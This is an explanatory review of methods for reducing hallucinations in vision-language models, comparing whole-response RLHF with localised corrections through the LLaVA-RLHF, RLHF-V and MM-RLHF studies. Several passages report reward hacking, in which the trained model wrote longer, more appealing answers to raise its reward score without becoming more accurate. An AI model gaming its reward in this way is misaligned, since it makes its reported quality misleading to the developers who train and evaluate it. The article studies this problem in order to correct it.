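# Learning from localised corrections versus RLHF in vision-language models

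## Why do vision-language models describe things that are not there, and what feedback can teach them not to?

A vision-language model, which many papers call a "multimodal large language model", is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about medical images. The answers often contain statements that the image does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. Since 2023, researchers have tried to train models not to hallucinate using two kinds of human feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare whole responses. Researchers train a second model to predict those people's choices, then train the vision-language model to write responses that the second model scores highly. With localised corrections, people mark or rewrite only the wrong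 words, and researchers train the vision-language model directly on those corrections.

### How the model turns an image into text

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model with a simple three-part design. The image encoder, a network called CLIP that was already trained to match pictures with captions, converts the image into a grid of vectors. The connector, in LLaVA a single matrix, maps each vector into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then takes these converted vectors and the user's question as input and generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

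At each step the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Write $x$ for the input (image and question together), $y$ for the response, $y_i$ for its $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ for the tokens before that one. The probability of a response of $L$ tokens is then

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i}).$$

Each token therefore depends on the image and also on the words already written, and the two can pull in different directions.

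Qwen3-VL (Qwen, 2025) still has the same three modules, with a small two-layer network as the connector. Some newer models train the encoder from scratch or drop it. In a controlled comparison, *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) found that an encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one, but models with no encoder did worse on visual questions, even with a larger language model to make up for the lost parameters.

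### What counts as a hallucination

In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5, a later version of LLaVA, to describe a picture in detail. The description included a "clock mounted on the wall", but the picture has no clock. When they asked the model whether there was a clock in the image, it answered "No".

Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, define a hallucination as content that the image fails to support or contradicts. This definition concerns correctness, not coverage (how much of the image the response mentions), so a response can be free of hallucinations while leaving out nearly everything. They sort the errors into inventions (such as the clock), things described wrongly, misread text, miscounts and a small remainder. They also count factual claims that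 nobody could check from the picture, but not hedged wording such as "it looks like", because they regard expressed uncertainty as desirable.

In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), annotators corrected responses to 1,400 prompts. Of the corrections, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions and 16.5% numbers, and the rest concerned attributes, actions and other errors. Human evaluators also found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of responses from GPT-4V, then the most advanced model available. Models have improved a great deal since, but *DreamRealm* (November 2026) still lists such errors as a major obstacle to reliable use.

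### Why imitation leaves the problem in place

LLaVA learned by imitation. Its developers first trained the connector alone on 595,000 images with captions, then trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 samples of instructions and answers. In both stages, the objective was to raise the probability of each token in a given target answer.

Many of the target answers were wrong. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the 158,000 samples from human captions and lists of object positions, without access to the images. In *HalluciDoctor*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) estimated that 28.1% of the sentences named an object that was absent from the image, 36.0% gave a wrong relation between objects and 33.7% gave a wrong attribute. One answer described people gathering to fly kites when they were sitting and watching. The checks relied on automatic detectors, so the percentages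 are rough. After the researchers removed the errors they could find and added examples of objects in unusual settings, models trained on the new data hallucinated 44.6% less in relative terms. This suggests that bad data explain much of the problem, although much of it remained after the data were cleaned.

Image processing can introduce errors into correct training data. Developers often crop training images at random for variety, and a crop can remove an object that the text still names. In the RLHF-V experiments, restoring random cropping during training raised the share of responses with a hallucination from 55.5% to 59.6% on a test of 146 samples. That is a difference of only six responses, so it is weak evidence that cropping increases hallucination.

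Even accurate descriptions can increase hallucination when used for training. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-VL, a much stronger model, describe images in detail, and trained LLaVA-1.5 on between 2,500 and 10,000 of the descriptions. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated more after the training, and the problem grew worse as they used more descriptions. Their explanation is that the stronger model mentions details the weaker one cannot detect, such as a computer mouse beside a laptop or a floor lamp in the background. The weaker model learns to mention such details without being able to detect them, and so adds a mirror or a poster that does not exist. LLaVA-1.5's score also fell on POPE, a test made of yes/no questions about objects, so the increase in hallucination was not only a result of longer descriptions leaving more room for error.

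Training on human-written captions can have the same effect. *ReflectCAP* (2026) reports that two recent models became substantially less factual after training on 9,647 detailed captions written by people. Training on captions of the same images from the paper's own automatic pipeline did not have this effect.

When a model cannot see something, it fills the gap largely with what usually appears in similar scenes in its training data, where roads go with cars and streets with people. RLHF-V measured this effect using the ten objects most common in living rooms, including books, chairs and remote controls. LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate for these objects was 25.2% over all test images and 41.8% on pictures of living rooms. GPT-4V's rate also rose, from 8.2% to 19.4%.

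Imitation does not directly correct hallucinations, because the target answers come from elsewhere and the model's own mistakes never enter the training. Raising the probability of the right token lowers the probability of all others at that position, but only when the preceding words are those of the target answer. If the model on its own would write "a clock mounted on the wall" when there is no clock, nothing in the training marks that phrase as a mistake. RLHF-V attributes the problem to this lack of positive and negative feedback.

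There is some reason to think feedback could work, since the model that described a nonexistent clock could also answer that it was absent. To test how common this is, Chen and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 images, asked it about each nonexistent object it had mentioned, and deleted the object whenever it answered "No". The share of descriptions with a nonexistent object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of nonexistent objects among all those mentioned fell from 14.3% to 9.3%. The test somewhat overstates the model's ability, because the researchers asked only about objects they already knew to be absent, so a model that answered "No" to every question would have scored perfectly.

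### Three kinds of feedback on the same clock

Suppose the model generates the sentence "There is a clock mounted on the wall above the sofa", but a framed picture hangs there.

In a whole-response comparison, an annotator picks the better of two descriptions of an image. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) told annotators to choose the response with less hallucination or, if neither had any, the more helpful one. If one description invents a clock on the wall and the other puts two cats on the sofa where there is one, the annotator has to decide which error is worse. The training data then record only which response won, not where the loser went wrong, and training will reinforce any errors in the winner.

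The RLHF-V paper gives a useful way to think about what such a choice contains. It splits the difference $Y$ between a preferred and a rejected response into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n.$$

Here $Y_p$ is the behaviour people want, such as being truthful. $Y_s$ is any shallow feature that happens to correlate with the preferred responses, such as a favourite word. $Y_n$ is the variation between two ways of wording the same thing. A model that learns $Y_s$ gets better at imitating preferred responses without becoming more truthful. $Y_n$ adds noise, so training needs more comparisons.

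An annotator can instead mark the wrong words, here "a clock". This shows where the error is but not what should replace it, which could be a picture, a mirror or bare wall. Training can make "clock" less likely but has no particular alternative to make more likely. Yu and colleagues raise this objection in the RLHF-V paper against earlier work by Gunjal and colleagues. People also disagree about where an error begins and ends. In one example from Mickus and colleagues, a model wrongly described a black sheep as grazing. Of three annotators, one marked four short stretches of the answer, another marked two longer ones, and the third marked all of it.

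With a rewrite, the annotator changes "a clock" to "a framed picture" and leaves the rest alone, which shows both where the error is and what the right answer is. Because the two versions share nearly all their wording, most of $Y_s$ and $Y_n$ drops out of the difference between them. RLHF-V is written as if all of it does, which is too strong. If annotators tend to delete errors rather than replace them, the corrected versions will be shorter, and a model could learn brevity instead of accuracy. Rewriting the wrong words also does not address anything the model failed to mention. And the annotator may supply a detail that the model cannot see, which would recreate the problem Chen and colleagues found with imitation.

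Comparisons still have some advantages over localised corrections. An annotator can prefer one response for its tone or usefulness even when there is no wrong word to fix, and can often tell which of two answers is worse without knowing the right one.

### From preferences to a training loss

A rewrite yields a pair of responses, the corrected one preferred and the original rejected, so the same mathematics can serve for comparisons and corrections. It begins with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of how people choose between two options. The model assumes that each response has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good it is. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the probability of that preference is

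$$p(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a response that leads by 2 wins about 88% of the time. Only the difference matters.

In RLHF the rewards come from a reward model, which researchers fit so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible under this formula. They then train the vision-language model to maximise reward minus a penalty:

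$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs $x$ from a dataset and responses $y$ that the model in training generates. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over those responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. The penalty is included because the reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those it learned from. Responses unlike those can score well without being good, which is known as reward hacking.

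Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can reach the same goal without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

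This is the reference model with each response made more or less likely according to its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. Writing the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ gives, for each input, $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*]$. The first term does not depend on $\pi_\theta$, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the ideal model is $\pi^*$.

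Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same input. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same in both and cancels. Now put the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, and write $\rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for how many times likelier it makes a response than the reference model does. Asking it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible leaves the DPO loss, an average over the recorded pairs:

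$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\Big)\Big].$$

Each training step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference model. The step is larger when the model currently ranks the rejected response above the preferred one. In the clock example, training makes the description with the framed picture more likely and the one with the clock less likely, which is the signal that imitation lacked.

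DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution, but in practice RLHF keeps sampling new responses from the model as it changes, whereas DPO works from a fixed set of response pairs. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO can hardly learn a preferred response that the reference model would almost never write.

Despite its name, RLHF-V uses no reinforcement learning. It trains on corrected responses with a variant of DPO that gives extra weight to the corrected words, and the paper describes this training as "supervised". LLaVA-RLHF, by Sun and colleagues, does use a reward model and reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues, like many researchers, count DPO as a form of RLHF. But comparing localised corrections with RLHF requires the narrower sense of the term, which is a reward model followed by reinforcement learning.

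### How researchers count hallucinations

The response-level hallucination rate is the share of responses that contain at least one hallucination. The mention-level rate is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image. If a model writes two descriptions that mention ten objects each, and the only error is a clock that isn't in the image, the response-level rate is 50% and the mention-level rate is 5%. The original LLaVA had a response-level rate of 63.0% and a mention-level rate of 29.5% on the same benchmark, so a reported figure means little unless the reader knows which rate it is.

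Neither rate measures how much of the image a response covers, so a model can lower both by describing less. LRV, a model whose training limits the length of its responses, had a response-level rate of 32.3% on that benchmark, about half of LLaVA's. But on a separate test of detailed description, LRV scored 47.3 and LLaVA scored 74.3.

Four benchmarks supply most of the figures in this literature:

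- Object HalBench asks for detailed descriptions of photographs and checks the objects mentioned against a full list of what each photograph contains. It gives both rates, and the LLaVA and LRV figures come from it.
- MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 open-ended questions about images, with GPT-4 as the grader. The RLHF-V team found GPT-4 unreliable at spotting hallucinations there and had people do it.
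- MHumanEval, from the RLHF-V team, combines 50 samples from Object HalBench with the 96 from MMHal-Bench, and human annotators label the wrong segments and the type of each error.
- AMBER, which Wang and colleagues released in 2023, covers several types of hallucination and needs no language model as a judge.

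## How does RLHF train a vision-language model, and where does it fail?

LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues released in September 2023, was the first vision-language model trained with RLHF. They applied the method, which had already worked for text chatbots, to versions of LLaVA with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B). Their paper describes both improvements and problems, and later systems have had much the same problems.

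### From supervised tuning to 10,000 comparisons

Training had three stages. The first was ordinary imitation learning on better data. The team trained on 98,000 of LLaVA's synthetic conversations, held back the other 60,000 for the later stages, and added 122,000 yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and photo captions built from human annotations. This stage alone raised the 7B model's accuracy on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general visual ability, from 38.7% to 52.1%.

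In the second stage, the team collected preferences. The tuned model generated new versions of the final answer for 10,000 of the held-back conversations. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then compared the answers in pairs. The comparisons cost about $3,000 in total, or 30 cents each.

The instructions ranked honesty above helpfulness and defined honesty to include admitting uncertainty. One example shown to workers has two descriptions of a busy shopping street. The first wrongly mentions an Apple store and parked vehicles, and the second wrongly mentions a man with an umbrella. The second is preferred because it has fewer errors, so the umbrella goes into the training data as part of a preferred response.

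Another example, as printed in the paper, contradicts itself. The first of two responses about a sleeping cat is labelled as having fewer hallucinations, but according to the explanation, it is wrong about the cat's paws and the second response is accurate. If the workers saw the example in that form, it taught them the wrong choice.

The team then trained a reward model on the comparisons. They modified the tuned 13B model to read the image, the question and a complete response, and to output a single number. They fitted this number to the workers' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. The one reward model had to learn both honesty and helpfulness. The team considered a separate honesty model but left it for later work.

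### How PPO turns one score into training for every word

In the third stage, the model wrote answers and learned from their scores. The prompts were the first question from each of the other 50,000 held-back conversations, plus 22,000 questions with known answers. The team dropped the later turns of each conversation because the answers before them might already contain hallucinations.

They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. It needs four models:

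- The policy is the vision-language model in training. It generates the responses, and it is the only one of the four that people use afterwards.
- The reference model, frozen at the start of this stage, serves only to compute the KL penalty.
- The reward model gives each finished response its score.
- The value model predicts, partway through a response, what score the finished response will get. It starts as a copy of the reward model and keeps learning during training.

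For a 7B policy with a 13B reward model, the four models add up to about 40 billion parameters. The team fitted them onto one GPU with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of a model's full weights. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. The resources PPO needs for its extra models are still a common complaint, repeated in *Beyond Saying Less* (2026).

Each round of training began with 512 new responses from the current policy. The reward model scored each one, and PPO worked out for every token whether the response had turned out better or worse than expected at that point. This quantity is called the advantage. With the settings that Sun and colleagues chose, the advantage of the $i$-th token is

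$$A_i=r(x,y)-\beta\sum_{j\ge i}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}-V(x,y_{<i}).$$

The first term is the reward model's score for the whole response. The second is the KL penalty on this token and all later ones, with $\beta$ set to 0.1. The third, $V$, is the score the value model predicted before the policy generated this token. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

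The score $r(x,y)$ is the same for every token, so PPO can locate an error within a response only through the value model. Suppose the policy describes a living room accurately for three sentences and then mentions a clock that isn't there. The value model predicted a score of 1.0, but the response gets 0.4. Ignoring the KL penalty, the accurate words before the clock all have an advantage of −0.6, the same as the clock. The words after the clock have an advantage of zero if the value model lowers its prediction to 0.4 once the clock appears, and −0.6 if the prediction stays at 1.0.

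PPO can still learn from such a signal. Accurate phrases also appear in responses that score well, so over many samples the penalties they wrongly receive average out, while the penalty for mentioning the clock remains. This takes a lot of samples, and it works only if the reward model scores responses lower for mentioning the clock in the first place.

PPO also limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy. Let $u_i$ be the probability that the policy now gives to token $y_i$, divided by the probability it gave when it generated the response. PPO maximises the average of

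$$\min\big(u_iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(u_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

where the clip function keeps $u_i$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, making a good token more than 20% likelier brings no further benefit in that round. The clip restrains each step, while the KL penalty restrains the total distance from the reference model.

Sun and colleagues ran about 500 rounds, so the reward model scored roughly 256,000 responses after learning from 10,000 human choices. Getting so many scores from relatively few human choices is a large part of RLHF's appeal, but it also means that any systematic error in the reward model affects training hundreds of thousands of times.

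### A reward model that misses the same things

The team's first attempts failed in two ways. First, the reward model sometimes missed hallucinations in the policy's responses. It had started from the same kind of tuned model as the policy and was also poor at interpreting images. If a policy describes a clock that isn't in the image because clocks are common in living rooms, a reward model with the same training is likely to rate the clock as plausible.

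The policy also learned to write longer answers, which tended to get higher scores, perhaps because people often prefer them when they can't find an error, and because writing more is easier for a model than interpreting images more accurately. Longer answers also leave more room for mistakes. The paper describes this as reward hacking, and research on the subject continues, for example in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

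The usual remedy for text models had been to keep collecting new human comparisons as the policy changed. Sun and colleagues rejected this as expensive, and they doubted that more comparisons would make the reward model better at seeing. They did four other things:

- They used a larger reward model with higher-resolution images. The 13B model took images of 336 by 336 pixels, and the 7B model took 256 by 256.
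- They gave the reward model facts about each image. For most photographs these were five captions written by people, and for some of the multiple-choice questions they were three written explanations of the answer. The reward model received these facts both when it learned from the comparisons and when it scored responses.
- They added a reward for correct answers to questions with a known answer. A correct answer earned 2 points and an incorrect one earned none.
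- They added a length penalty in proportion to the number of tokens.

Factually augmented RLHF gives the captions to the reward model but not to the policy, so the policy cannot come to depend on them. If a response mentions a clock in a living room and none of the image's five captions does, the captions give the reward model some evidence that the clock is not there. But captions cover only the main contents of a picture, so they help little with small background objects. A reward model that relies on them too heavily could also penalise a true detail that no caption mentions. The method also needs training images that people have already captioned.

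The length penalty varied with the type of request. For requests to describe an image in detail, 100 extra tokens lowered the score by about 4.5 points, more than twice what a correct answer added elsewhere. The same number of extra tokens lowered the score by about 1.1 points for general questions, but raised it by about 0.3 points for questions that called for complex reasoning.

### What the remedies changed

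Sun and colleagues tested the parts of their method on the 7B model. GPT-4 grades two of their benchmarks. LLaVA-Bench measures general quality as a percentage of the rating GPT-4's own text-only answers receive. MMHal-Bench rates each response from 0 to 6, with a maximum of 2 if it contains a hallucination.

| Training of the 7B model | MMBench | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
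| Supervised tuning only | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Plain RLHF, 7B reward model | 50.8 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Plain RLHF, 13B reward model | 48.9 | 82.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Factually augmented RLHF, 13B reward model | 51.4 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Plain RLHF made answers more appealing without making them more accurate. Moving to the larger reward model added 5.6 points on LLaVA-Bench and nothing on MMHal-Bench. Only the augmented version improved the MMHal-Bench score. The experiment did not test the captions separately from the other changes to the reward, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from giving the reward model facts and how much from discouraging long answers.

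Factually augmented RLHF raised the average score on MMHal-Bench, but an appendix to the paper shows that it did not reduce the share of responses with a hallucination. That share was 67% after supervised tuning and 68% after RLHF for the 7B model, and 55% and 57% for the 13B model. With 96 questions, these differences amount to one or two responses, so they are best read as no change. The average score rose because RLHF made the answers more informative, which GPT-4 also rewards. It gives responses with a hallucination 0 to 2 points and responses without one 3 to 6, with more informative responses scoring higher in each range. Nearly all of the fall in hallucination came from the supervised stage, since the original LLaVA models had rates of 76% (7B) and 84% (13B).

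The LLaVA-Bench gain may partly reflect answer length. The 7B model's score rose by about 4 points each on conversation and detailed description, but by 14.5 points on complex reasoning, where training had rewarded longer answers. Sun and colleagues note that automatic graders tend to favour longer answers.

One of the paper's showcase examples illustrates the problem. Asked where a photograph was taken, the supervised model correctly answered that it was at the Houston airport. The RLHF model gave a three-sentence answer, which the paper presents as more helpful. It placed the scene in the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport and said that a sign gave the airport's name, but according to the human-written reference answer, the sign reads "Welcome to Houston, Texas".

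On MMBench, a test of general ability, factually augmented RLHF lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 52.1% to 51.4% but raised the 13B model's from 57.5% to 60.1%. The team concluded that RLHF should not harm larger models. Results from two model sizes are weak evidence for that, especially as the larger model also received higher-resolution images. POPE scores fell by about a point at both sizes, mainly because the models had become more cautious about answering "yes". The 7B model answered "yes" to 41.8% of the questions, down from 47.1%, although "yes" is the right answer to half of them.

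### What comparisons can teach that corrections cannot

Comparing whole responses can still be a good way to collect feedback, because people want more from a vision-language model than fewer hallucinations. They also want it to answer the question they asked, say when the picture isn't enough to answer it, and refuse dangerous requests. An answer can be accurate but rude, evasive or useless, and a comparison records that people liked it less.

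Sun and colleagues also asked the models for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle in a picture where nobody is riding one. The original LLaVA answered that it was a woman, and the supervised model answered that it was a man. The RLHF model answered that the picture shows only a parked motorcycle and doesn't give enough information. It went on to speculate about the rider, but its answer was still an improvement because it didn't accept the question's false assumption.

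RLHF's other advantage is that it samples new responses from the policy throughout training. If the policy starts making a new kind of mistake halfway through, the mistake appears in the next batch and the reward model can penalise it. A fixed set of corrections covers only the mistakes that some model made when people collected the data. Sun and colleagues found some evidence that this matters when they used their reward model to filter LLaVA's original training data and trained by imitation on the best-scoring part. LLaVA-Bench scores rose by less than one point and the other benchmarks hardly changed. One explanation they offer is that the filtered data still contained no negative feedback on the model's own hallucinations.

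In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of what models can learn from comparisons. They selected 30,000 questions about images, videos and safety, and collected answers from strong models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-72B. Over two months, more than 50 annotators and eight experts scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, ranked the answers and wrote down their reasons. Questions with long answers took more than eight minutes each on average. If all the answers were poor, the annotators wrote a correct one, and if all were good, they added errors to one to create a contrast. This produced about 120,000 ranked pairs.

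Zhang and colleagues also had the reward model write a critique of each response, then score the response based on that critique. For training, they used GPT-4o to expand the annotators' short notes into fuller explanations. On 170 test pairs from their own data, a 7B reward model without critiques picked the better response 75% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o. Training it to write critiques raised this to 85%, and replacing its critiques with human ones raised it to 93%. The last figure is an upper limit because a human critique more or less contains the verdict. Still, it suggests that the reward model's main difficulty is detecting errors rather than weighing them, the same weakness Sun and colleagues tried to fix with captions. On a separate benchmark, the 7B reward model scored only 50.5% on hallucination, compared with 67.6% for GPT-4o.

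Despite the project's name, the final training uses a variant of DPO, not reinforcement learning. This variant gives more weight to pairs of responses whose reward-model scores are further apart. The results are therefore evidence about whole-response comparisons, not about PPO.

The largest gains were in conversation and safety. On a test of real user questions, the win rate of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a later relative of LLaVA, against other models rose from 15.2% to 37.2%. Its average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2% to 13.9%, but it became somewhat worse at identifying risks in images.

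Hallucination rates changed much less. On Object HalBench, the response-level rate fell from 44.0% to 41.7% and the mention-level rate from 8.5% to 7.7%. On MMHal-Bench, the average score rose from 3.22 to 4.08 while the hallucination rate stayed at 38.5%, the same pattern as with LLaVA-RLHF. Hallucination rates may have changed little because the compared answers came mostly from other, much larger models, so the 7B model's own typical hallucinations seldom appeared among the rejected responses.

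If that is the reason, comparisons between a model's own responses should do better. Zhang and colleagues tried something close to this by sampling up to eight answers per question from the 7B model, ranking them with a reward model and training on the resulting pairs. Better reward models gave slightly better results, but training on the human-ranked answers from stronger models worked far better overall. On some hard multiple-choice questions, all eight samples were wrong, so ranking them could not supply a right answer. The experiment used DPO and measured general ability more than hallucination, so it leaves the question about hallucination open. It does show that a model learning from its own samples has to get the answer right at least some of the time.

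### How open models use RLHF now

Recent open vision-language models still go through a stage that their developers call RLHF or preference alignment. Since 2023, developers have begun running it alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, counting and locating objects. They also often use other AI models to make the judgements that people used to make, partly because of cost. *MSRL* (2026) calls large new sets of human preferences over images "prohibitively expensive" and trains its reward model mostly on preferences about text.

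The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes the method closest to LLaVA-RLHF. The 10-billion-parameter model learned by PPO with a value model, using the same advantage settings as Sun and colleagues. It had 600 rounds of training on checkable tasks, then 300 rounds of RLHF on open-ended prompts. In each RLHF round, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 512 prompts, for about 1.2 million responses across the 300 rounds. The reward model reasoned in words before scoring each response against an answer from a stronger model. Extra penalties removed all reward from responses with made-up references or links and lowered it for unjustified certainty.

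Xiaomi's MiMo-VL, a 7B model, has no value model. According to the *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025), it learned by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their scores. If response $k$ has the score $r_k$, every token in it gets the advantage

$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $G$ is the number of responses in the group. With four descriptions that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, every token of the last one has an advantage of about −1.4, including all its accurate words. GRPO is cheaper than PPO, but it gives up the one component that could locate an error within a response.

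Xiaomi trained its reward models for RLHF on pairs ranked by an advanced vision-language model rather than by people. It also removed the KL penalty and trained on checkable tasks and preferences at the same time. The combined training improved most results, and the model gained 22 rating points in head-to-head comparisons judged by GPT-4o. But the tasks interfered with each other. Reasoning problems pushed the model towards longer responses, while counting and locating objects pushed it towards shorter ones, and the combined model had trouble matching models trained on a single task. Sun and colleagues had already needed different length penalties for different kinds of question.

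Qwen kept the idea behind factual augmentation in the last stage of training Qwen3-VL. Judge models scored each response against a reference answer, so they did not have to rely only on what they could make out in the image. Qwen used simple rules instead where they could check the answer, partly because rules are harder to exploit than a learned reward model. It also added tasks, such as counting objects in unusual pictures, chosen to trigger false assumptions the model had learned by imitation.

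The Qwen team found that general reinforcement learning was an inefficient way to remove rare faults, such as repetition or mixing two languages. Few sampled responses contain these faults, so training gets little signal about them. The team therefore collected prompts known to provoke the faults and penalised them there. Hallucinations raise a related problem within a single response. *Beyond Saying Less* points out that the invented part is often a small portion of an otherwise accurate text, but one score has to cover the whole response.

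## How are localised corrections collected, and do they cost less than comparisons?

One score for a whole response gives little information about an error a few words long, so an alternative is to have people point out the error. In 2023, two teams collected this kind of feedback on image descriptions, one by having annotators mark the wrong words and the other by having them rewrite those words. Both tasks probably take longer than picking the better of two responses, so localised feedback saves money only if a model learns more from each item.

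### Marking the wrong words

*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) introduced M-HalDetect, a dataset of 16,000 image descriptions with labels on parts of sentences. The 4,000 images came from the validation set of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The team avoided COCO's training set because models trained on it might repeat memorised text. InstructBLIP, an open vision-language model, wrote four descriptions of each image. The team added their own prompts because those from LLaVA's training data produced descriptions that were too similar.

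Ten annotators did the labelling with a tool from Scale AI, the data-labelling company where the researchers worked. To qualify, they had to pass a training course with at least 85% accuracy on example tasks. They then saw an image with its four descriptions and sorted the text into four categories:

- Accurate text mentions objects that are in the image and describes them and their relationships correctly.
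- Inaccurate text mentions absent objects, describes real ones wrongly or draws an implausible conclusion.
- Analysis is interpretation, such as a remark that a snowboarder seems to be enjoying the weather.
- Unsure was a last resort for text that fitted none of the other three.

Annotators could label part of a sentence. If a description gave the wrong size for an object in the image, they could mark only the word for its size. Sentences with errors tended to be wrong either throughout or in just a few words.

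Annotators could skip some words, such as connectors or openings like "The image features", and any word without a label counted as accurate. This saved time, but any error an annotator overlooked went into the data as accurate text.

*ZINA* (2025) had 211 annotators label the hallucinated parts of 6,854 descriptions, without rewriting them. It used 20,000 synthetic samples to train a model that edits errors.

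### Rewriting the wrong words

In RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues asked annotators to correct responses directly by replacing the wrong segments and leaving the rest unchanged. They took about 1,400 prompts from an existing instruction dataset and a set of GPT-4-written requests for detailed descriptions. Muffin, the vision-language model they wanted to improve, generated the responses, so the corrections addressed its own mistakes.

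The corrected responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, which is about one correction for every 24 words and about 3,700 corrections in total. Most corrections concerned objects, positions and numbers, while 10.0% concerned attributes, 5.3% actions and 6.8% other errors.

Two independent responses each have merits and flaws, and Yu and colleagues write that annotators usually cannot agree on how to rank them. A minimal edit to a single response avoids this problem and should also remove the shallow features and variation in wording that make whole-response comparisons hard to learn from.

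This works only if annotators change nothing but the errors, and the RLHF-V paper has no direct evidence that they did. It does not report agreement between annotators on either corrections or comparisons. It gives the length of the responses after correction but not before, so readers cannot tell whether the corrections also favoured shorter responses.

### Annotators change more than the errors

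Research on machine translation gives a better idea of how people correct text. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) recruited ten students, most of them training as translators or interpreters, to work on German machine translations of English TED talks. Each student marked errors in 100 sentences, corrected another 100 and chose between the two methods for 100 more.

The students changed more than twice as many words when correcting sentences as they marked in the marking task. They left 273 sentences (26%) unmarked but only 3 (0.3%) unchanged. Some of the changes were purely stylistic, and minimal edits are supposed to exclude those. In a translation of "It was a thick forest", for example, one student fixed the word for "thick" but also replaced the German for "it was" with a longer phrase that means the same.

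The students also missed errors. The translation had turned the software name "cadnano" into "Caboano", and the corrected version kept the mistake. Kreutzer and colleagues found that mistakes that leave a sentence fluent tend to go uncorrected when the sentence has more obvious problems. Hallucinations are usually fluent too, so people who correct image descriptions may well miss some.

Over-editing may have been less common in RLHF-V because its annotators only had to fix statements that contradicted the image, whereas a translator can always find a better phrase. But the translation study shows that corrections can include unnecessary changes, so someone has to check them.

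### What an edit cannot express

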